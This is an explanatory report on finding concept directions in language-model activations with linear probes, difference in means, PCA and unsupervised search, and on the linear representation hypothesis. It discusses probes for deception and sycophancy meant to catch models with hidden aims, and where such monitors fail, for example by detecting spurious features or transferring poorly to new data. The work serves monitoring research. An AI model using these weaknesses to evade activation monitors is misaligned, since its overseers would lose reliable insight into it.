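# Finding and using concept directions in neural networks without explaining their neurons

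## What a concept direction is

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal numbers along which those numbers vary with a human concept, such as truth, harm or deception. Researchers usually find one by comparing what the network computes on inputs that have the concept with what it computes on inputs that lack it, often without knowing what any single part of the network does. They then use it to watch for the concept while the model runs, or to push the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. According to *Monitoring concepts*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on this full time. Much of the interest comes from the hope of a monitor that takes little compute and catches a model with hidden bad aims even when everything the model does looks safe.

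Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so the anatomy of such a model comes first.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the units of text the model processes, such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each input token, called the token's embedding, and then refines that list through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers.

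A layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "bank" can pick up something from "river" a few words earlier. The MLP works on each token's list separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so that after layer $i$ the list for a given token is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

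where $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention block and MLP, and $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

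The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 50 layers and a stream 5,000 numbers wide produces 25 million unlabeled numbers in the stream alone while it reads a hundred-token prompt.

In this report, an activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input, usually one token. A neuron is one entry in that list. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation but, like many papers, uses the word only for the entries of a list inside each MLP. That list typically has about four times as many entries as the residual stream.

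### Directions and the dot product

An activation with $n$ entries is a point in $n$-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is another arrow in the same space. Researchers usually scale it to length one because only its orientation matters. The dot product of the two arrows, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, then measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

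$$d \cdot h = d_1h_1 + d_2h_2 + \dots + d_nh_n$$

For example, suppose the direction in a three-dimensional space is $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The dot product of $d$ with the activation $(3, 1, 2)$ is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, and with $(1, -1, 2)$ it is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. If $d$ tracks harmfulness, the input that produced the first activation is the more harmful one. Changing the third entry of either activation would not change its score, because the third entry of $d$ is zero. Any one direction ignores most of what an activation contains, which makes it simple to use but also means it can miss things.

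A linear probe is a direction with a threshold, and it flags any activation whose dot product with the direction is above that threshold. Many probes also convert the dot product to a number between 0 and 1, which people treat as the probability that the concept is present. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes this common form, called logistic regression.

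The direction $d$ can also be used to change an activation. Adding $2d$ to $(3, 1, 2)$ gives $(4.2, 2.6, 2)$. This raises the score, the dot product with $d$, by 2 to 4.6 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to $d$ unchanged. Adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs is called steering.

A single neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in one entry and 0 everywhere else. In the residual stream, directions like this are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would change the number in every entry without changing anything the model does. So entry 1,417 of the stream is no more likely to have a meaning than a direction that mixes a thousand entries.

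The list inside the MLP is different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which ties the computation to those axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such axes a privileged basis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Arguments about whether neurons are readable are mostly about these entries, the MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron also has a direction, the fixed vector that it multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

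Each direction comes from a particular layer. Because all layers share one stream, researchers can look for the same direction at other layers, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) states explicitly. But they have to check whether a direction found at layer 20 still tracks its concept at layer 30.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

According to the standard account, a neuron in a neural network rarely stands for just one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. If each neuron stood for one concept, one could watch for deception by finding the deception neuron, and there would be no need for directions that combine several neurons.

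A concept affects many neurons, each of which also responds to other things. A combination of these neurons can distinguish the concept even when no single neuron can. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on threats and recipes, and another outputs 1 on threats and football reports. Neither can pick out threats on its own, but their sum is 2 on threats and 1 on recipes and football reports, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the threats from the rest. A dot product computes this kind of weighted sum of neuron outputs.

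The leading explanation for the mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) regard the evidence for superposition as ample.

Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputed much of this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. On this view, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing comes from neurons extending to related patterns. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a companion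 paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) defend a more careful version of this view and grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

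The number of neurons with "one job" depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges and as Tigges and colleagues do too. Still, it no longer seems safe to state as fact that most neurons in modern models respond to several unrelated things. Concept directions rely on the claim that concepts spread over many neurons, which has held up better. Shone and Dunlap, who argue for reading neurons, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. Replying to the Goodfire work in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) wrote that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total.

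Someone could also know what activates every neuron in a network and still have little idea how millions of them together produce an answer. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by *Media Monitor* (2026). His estimate is therefore compatible with Cammarata's figure of 90%.

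### Working upward and working downward

Mechanistic interpretability is research that aims to explain how a network's parts compute its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers work from the bottom up, picking out small units, usually neurons or learned features, and tracing how they influence one another. The result is a circuit, a small part of the network's computation that accounts for its behaviour on some task. For instance, a circuit for subject–verb agreement would show which units represent that "the parents" is plural and how they raise the probability of "are" relative to "is".

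In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a "top-down" approach that "treats representations as the fundamental unit of analysis", where a representation is a pattern across a population of neurons. The researcher first chooses a concept, such as honesty, then gives the model inputs that differ in honesty, records the activations, and looks for a direction that separates them. Zou and colleagues divide the work into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes the activations to alter behaviour. They also distinguish concepts, such as truthfulness or utility, from functions, such as lying. Functions are things a model does, so studying them requires inputs that get the model to do them.

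Zou and colleagues borrowed the contrast from neuroscience. One tradition, named after Charles Sherrington, explains thought by the connections between individual neurons, while another, which they call Hopfieldian, explains it by the activity of whole populations without describing how the neurons are connected. They thought the first approach had explained simple mechanisms well and complex ones poorly, and they expected the same for artificial networks. Finding circuits also took a lot of manual work in 2023.

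A search that starts from a concept finds only what someone thought to look for. If a model has a dangerous trait that nobody has named, no one will write the inputs that would expose it. Sparse autoencoders, the tool in *Towards Monosemanticity*, fall between the strategies on this point. They split activations into thousands of rarely active features without anyone specifying the concepts first, and people work out afterwards what each feature means. Each feature also has a direction, a unit vector in activation space. The two camps therefore disagree more about how much one can do with a direction before knowing what produces it than about whether directions exist.

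### Readable, used, understood

Suppose a probe separates a model's deceptive replies from its honest ones very well. Someone will say that the model "has a deception direction", and that phrase can mean at least three things:

- People can read the concept from the activations.
- The model uses what they read, so that its behaviour would change if that information changed.
- Researchers know how the model computes the concept and what it does with the result.

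A good score on fresh examples supports only the claim that the concept is readable, and even this claim can be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with its target. For example, a probe that seems to read parts of speech might be reading word frequency. Later layers may also never use the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between what one could decode from an activation and what the rest of the network actually decodes from it.

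If a model is asked "Combien font sept fois huit ?", a probe could very likely read from its activations that the question is in French. The model needs that fact to choose the language of its reply, but not necessarily to arrive at 56. Whether a model uses some information therefore depends on the behaviour in question, and the usual test is to remove or alter the information and see whether that behaviour changes. A probe's failure to read some information is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives cases in which parts of a network affect the output although probes recover little from them.

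Even a successful intervention shows only that the direction affects the output. It does not show which layers wrote to it, what information they used, or how later layers use the direction. That is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

A concept direction has to meet different requirements for different uses. A monitor only needs the concept to be readable from the direction, even if the model doesn't use that direction, though things other than the concept can also trigger the monitor. Suppressing a behaviour by changing activations requires the model to use the direction, or at least to respond when its activations are shifted along it. Researchers disagree about whether safety work also requires understanding the mechanism.

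### Scoring a detector

A concept can be more or less readable. Suppose a probe scores four deceptive replies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, so choosing one means trading missed deceptive replies against wrongly flagged honest ones. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies that it flags.

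| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC measures how well the probe separates deceptive replies from honest ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random deceptive reply scores above a random honest one. (AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.) This example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The deceptive replies at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five honest ones, the reply at 0.6 scores above four, and the reply at 0.3 scores above three. The deceptive reply therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well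 below 0.5 means that the direction is reversed.

A probe with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as a monitor, because AUROC doesn't account for how rarely the concept occurs. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, then 100,000 replies include 100 deceptive ones. With a threshold of 0.5 and the rates in the table, the probe would flag 75 of those along with 19,980 honest replies, so fewer than one in 250 flagged replies would be deceptive. For heavy traffic, a more useful measure is the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1% or less.

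## How a direction is computed from examples

Most of the difficulty in computing a concept direction is in choosing the examples, because the fitting step will use any difference between inputs with the concept and inputs without it, including unintended differences.

### Writing the pairs and recording activations

Researchers usually write contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, paired "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the sentences have in common, such as their subject and grammar, and should leave mostly the difference in truth. Vicidomini did not make false versions by inserting "not", because negation itself changes activations and shifts every later word by one position.

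Deception is harder to put into pairs because the same words can be honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused a design that keeps the reply identical and varies only the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message. One system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that it was an honest assistant, and the other told it that it was a deceptive one. The user then asked for a fact, and the reply stopped five words before its end, so the model could still have finished it honestly or deceptively. They recorded activations only from the reply. If they had included the system prompt, a probe could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive".

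Bajwa and Poesio's pairs for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, posed a different problem. In one pair, a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or answers Kyrgyzstan. A probe trained only on pairs like this could learn to detect agreement instead of sycophancy. So in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a professor who is right. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether this kept their probes from relying on agreement.

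Zou and colleagues thought that a model might not represent honesty strongly when it just read honest and dishonest texts. So they put each text into a template with a question about how much of the concept the text contained, ending just before the answer. For behaviors such as lying, they ran the same request with two prompts, only one of which included an instruction to perform the behavior, and recorded activations at every token of the reply.

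The researchers run the model on each input and save its activation at a chosen layer, usually for the last token. In most current language models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Some probes combine activations from many tokens instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, each saved activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then fit a direction to these lists, choose a threshold, and test the resulting probe on examples not used in the fitting.

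### Difference in means

The simplest way to fit a direction is to average the activations with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and a researcher recorded these four:

| Activation | Statement | Score along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | true | 7 |
| (4, 2) | true | 10 |
| (1, 1) | false | 3 |
| (2, 0) | false | 4 |

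The mean activation is (3.5, 1.5) for the true statements and (1.5, 0.5) for the false ones, so the direction, which is the difference between them, is (2, 1). The point halfway between the means, (2.5, 1), has a score of 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 = 6, so 6 is a natural threshold. A new activation of (3, 0.5) scores 6.5, so the probe narrowly classifies the statement as true. Scaling the direction to length one would scale the scores and the threshold equally, so no classification would change.

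With contrast pairs, the difference in means equals the average of the differences within pairs. Here the differences are (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) and (4, 2) − (2, 0) = (2, 2), and their average is again (2, 1).

This method needs no training and has no settings to tune. It assumes that everything other than the concept averages out to the same value in both groups. If the true statements are longer on average, the direction will partly track length. A single extreme example can also distort the direction. Changing (4, 2) to (4, 20) would turn the direction into (2, 10) and raise the halfway score to 60. The true statement at (3, 1) would then score 16 and be classified as false.

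The research group EleutherAI showed mathematically that neutralising the difference in means is both necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear method could read about a two-valued concept.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression finds a direction by adjusting it repeatedly until the predicted labels fit the examples as well as possible. Alain and Bengio trained such classifiers on every layer of image-recognition networks and called them "probes" (*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, 2016). They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Concept activation vectors, a later method for image networks, also come from linear classifiers.

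Alain and Bengio's probes chose among many classes. With only two, the probe computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is the direction, $b$ sets the threshold, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. An example with the concept adds about 0.1 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

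If logistic regression begins with $w$ and $b$ at zero, it gives every example a probability of 0.5. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first training step then moves $w$ exactly along the difference in means, which is (2, 1) in the worked example. After that, examples that the probe already classifies confidently have less and less influence. If the classes are fully separable and training continues long enough, $w$ turns towards the direction whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes. For the four statements above, that direction is (1, 1), with a threshold of 3. The two probes agree about all four statements and about (3, 0.5), but not about (2, 1.5). The difference in means scores that activation 5.5, below its threshold of 6, and classifies it as false, while logistic regression scores it 3.5, above its threshold of 3, and classifies it as true.

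*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a more systematic reason for the difference in means and logistic regression to disagree. Suppose that truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about a city, moves it by (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The true statements are then at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference in means is (2, 0), which is exactly how truth changes the activations. But one false statement scores higher along this direction than one true statement, so no threshold separates the classes. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which separates them perfectly because the city feature cancels out along it, leaving both true statements with a score of 1 and both false ones with −1. This direction is 45 degrees away from the one along which truth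 varies.

Which is better depends on the purpose. A monitor benefits from cancelling unrelated variation, as long as that variation stays the same in use. Someone who wants to push activations from "false" to "true" would do better with (2, 0), which takes (1, 2) exactly to (3, 2). Marks and Tegmark connect the two methods with a correction that replaces the score $d \cdot h$ by

$$d^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$$

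where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activation's entries vary together within each class. The correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data, and the same spread in both classes, it yields the direction that logistic regression finds. They applied it only to test data from the same source as the training data, where they knew the covariance.

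*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes this contrast as one between probes that assume a geometry and probs that only maximise the probability of the correct labels. Logistic regression is often slightly more accurate. It was among the most accurate methods in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), where difference in means did reasonably well, and it was the best probing method tested in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. Marks and Tegmark found that difference in means did worse than logistic regression on a model with 7 billion parameters but about as well on models with 13 and 70 billion. When Bajwa and Poesio tested both methods on new kinds of data, the best logistic regression probe for detecting high-stakes conversations had an AUROC of 0.774 and the best difference-in-means probe 0.737. For sycophancy, a difference-in-means probe did best, with 0.879.

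### The main axis of the pair differences

Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the differences within contrast pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, the first principal component is the direction $v$ of length one that maximises

$$\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

In the worked example the differences are (2, 0) and (2, 2), and $v$ is about (0.85, 0.53). The difference in means, scaled to the same length, is about (0.89, 0.45), so the two directions are nearly the same here.

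Because the formula squares each term, reversing a difference doesn't change the result. The researcher therefore needs to know that the two statements in a pair differ in truth, but not which one is true. A few labels are then enough to determine which end of the axis means "true". Zou and colleagues also used labels to choose the layer, and report that 5 to 128 inputs are typically enough. They reversed some of the differences on purpose because standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs, which would be the difference in means if every difference ran from false to true.

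The method assumes that the concept is the largest thing the differences have in common. Something that points one way in half the pairs and the opposite way in the other half cancels out of an average, but it can still dominate a sum of squares. Vicidomini saw this in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B after mixing ordinary pairs with negated ones. The top component had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with a direction that ranks true statements high when they are affirmative and low when they contain "not". (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one, so it is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.) Its similarity was only 0.157 with the direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement. Averaging the labelled differences gives this second direction, which ranked held-out negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954.

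Even without negation, the top component can perform worse than logistic regression. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, it had an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.989 for logistic regression. On a mixture of two harder datasets, it had 0.638, against 0.841. Vicidomini takes the gap as a sign that truth occupies more than one dimension. However, a logistic regression probe also scores activations along one direction, so part of the gap may arise only because the direction of greatest variation is not the one that best separates true from false statements.

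### Setting the threshold and testing the probe

The halfway point between the means is a sensible threshold if the two classes are equally spread out and both kinds of error are equally bad. In deployed monitors, one kind of error is usually much worse than the other. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on a separate validation set. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless question about security. Flagging ordinary traffic had the largest weight because attacks are rare.

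A direction has to be tested on examples that weren't used to fit it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained on 70% of their examples and tested on the other 30%. For simple facts, this left 1,116 training statements, far fewer than the 4,096 entries in each activation. With more entries than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a high training score is little evidence that the probe will work on new examples. Vicidomini also kept both members of a pair in the same set, training or test, because they share a topic.

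Held-out examples from the same dataset still share its quirks. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes reached an AUROC of up to 1.000 on held-out facts. On a second dataset where, as in training, only the system prompt differed between honest and deceptive cases, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. On role-play scenarios, where the honest and deceptive replies had different wording, the best probe reached only 0.706. The kind of test data affected the scores far more than the choice between logistic regression and difference in means. Kramár and colleagues therefore made every test set deliberately different from the training data.

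### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are a problem if a model contains information that people lack, or has learned to give answers that only look right to its graders. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction with the logical properties that truth should have.

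CCS begins by answering each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After recording the activations, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. Otherwise a probe could meet all the conditions that follow just by detecting the word "Yes". The probe has the same form as in logistic regression, and gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises the average of two terms added together:

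$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the answers is true. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, or 0.85 in the first case. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set, so their results depended on labels for that one choice.

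Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The averages leave out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrong answers before each question. This cut the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since a prefix of correct answers affected the models in much the same way. The result therefore may not show that CCS can recover correct answers from a model's activations when its output is wrong.

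In the same experiments, taking the first principal component of the normalised pair differences gave 70.1% accuracy, even though it uses neither term of the loss. This was already a hint that the logical conditions contributed little to the method's accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss cannot single out knowledge. Their proof works for any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. A probe that gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to questions with the property, and the reverse to the rest, has zero loss because the probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. It therefore scores as well as a probe for truth. The proof does not show whether a linear probe can express such a property or whether training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

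Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. In many runs, which differed only in their random starting values, it separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it might only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer about companies. Nearly half the CCS runs reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies and did well on everything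 else. PCA mostly avoided that mistake, though it had also failed in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The activations still contained the information about sentiment, and the labels determined which of several prominent features was fitted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to the normalisation step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

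Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble, because a language model probably represents the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs are also consistent. This is a conjecture, but anyone who proposes such a method should now show that it finds the model's own knowledge. They also point out that labels are limited because they record what people know, not what the model knows.

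### How layer, token and wording change the direction

A layer cannot add information about the input, but it can make information easier to read with a linear probe. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. In language models the best layer is often nearer the middle, and it varies with the concept. Of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

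Changing the layer can also change what the direction tracks. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of the same model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of this kind. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. They may have been tracking whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, the same procedure gave a direction that worked for both kinds of statement. Testing only on held-out statements of the first kind would not have revealed this difference.

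Trying every layer and keeping the best one inflates the score. When Vicidomini scrambled the labels within pairs and then picked the best layer, the average AUROC was 0.588 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. Researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test data.

The choice of token can matter just as much. Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the full stop ending each statement. When they used the last word instead, the main axes sometimes separated statements by that word, and those ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. Vicidomini found that without the full stop, even a probe on the embeddings, before the model had computed anything, scored slightly above chance on average. Including the full stop makes the last token always the same, so a probe on its embedding can do no better than chance.

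Whether the last token or an average over tokens works better depends on the concept. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy examples, the agreeing and disagreeing replies differ mainly in their last word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal. But any part of a conversation can make it high-stakes, and last-token probes did worst at detecting this, with AUROCs of about 0.69.

The text around the statements can change the direction computed from them. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the directions fitted to the two versions were nearly at right angles in the early and middle layers. Directions fitted under differently worded questions were much more alike, which suggests that the presence of a question mattered more than its wording. Adding the question also changed the last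 token from a full stop to a colon, but restoring the full stop gave similar results. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements were much less accurate when the same facts followed a question.

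## Theory of why concepts might lie along directions

The fitting methods in the previous section return a direction for any labelled examples, even if the model does not store the concept along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models do store concepts along directions. It grew out of work on word vectors, which are embeddings of whole words.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

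Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the word vectors from a neural language model trained on broadcast news. Pairs of words with the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". To test this, they wrote 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", computed

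$$y = x_{\text{saw}} - x_{\text{see}} + x_{\text{return}}$$

and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to $y$. Their best vectors answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of 1%. The accuracy was 62% for verbs but only 24% for adjectives. Later word vectors were just as uneven. One well-known set, GloVe, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

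### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people used "linear representation" for three different claims, and worked out when they coincide. Their theory concerns the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text $x$ into an activation $\lambda(x)$, and it has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)}$. For the concept male/female, the three claims are:

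- The concept is a direction in the output space. The differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and so on all point the same way.
- A linear probe can read the concept from $\lambda(x)$.
- Adding some vector to $\lambda(x)$ makes female words more likely without affecting unrelated concepts, such as whether the output is in French.

The second claim follows from the first. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", then

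$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big[\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big]$$

If all the differences point the same way, a probe along that direction works for every pair. It measures the gender of the word the model is about to produce, which is more specific than what most probes measure.

The third claim usually needs a different vector. Suppose the output space has two dimensions, the male-to-female direction is (1, 0), and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to $\lambda$ raises the score for female words by 1, but it also raises the score for French words by 1, because the dot product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the score for female words by 1 without changing the score for French words, so it is the direction for changing gender, even though (1, 0) is the direction for reading it.

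Park and colleagues proved that one vector can do both jobs if the dot product is replaced by a "causal inner product". Under this alternative measure, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's vectors, which gives

$$\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the direction for reading a concept and $\bar\lambda$ the one for changing it. Marks and Tegmark's correction has the same form but works the other way, turning a direction along which truth varies into one for reading it.

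The proof assumes that each concept has two values, that the output word reveals which value it has, and that enough independent concepts exist to span the space. The estimate also assumes that, for a random word in the vocabulary, the value of one concept gives no information about another. Training alone cannot determine the right measure of angle, because one can stretch or skew the space of $\lambda$ and make the opposite change to $\gamma$ without affecting any output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

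Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the differences within word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When they added increasing multiples of the male-to-female vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

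They also found that most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what this result shows, and Lee and colleagues cite a finding that the kind of transformation this inner product involves can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular.

The theorems don't directly cover the previous section's probes for truth and deception, because those probes mostly use middle layers and the theorems apply only to the last. There is also no list of word pairs in which the two words differ only in truthfulness, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that next-token training itself encourages linear structure,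 but its analysis is also about the last layer.

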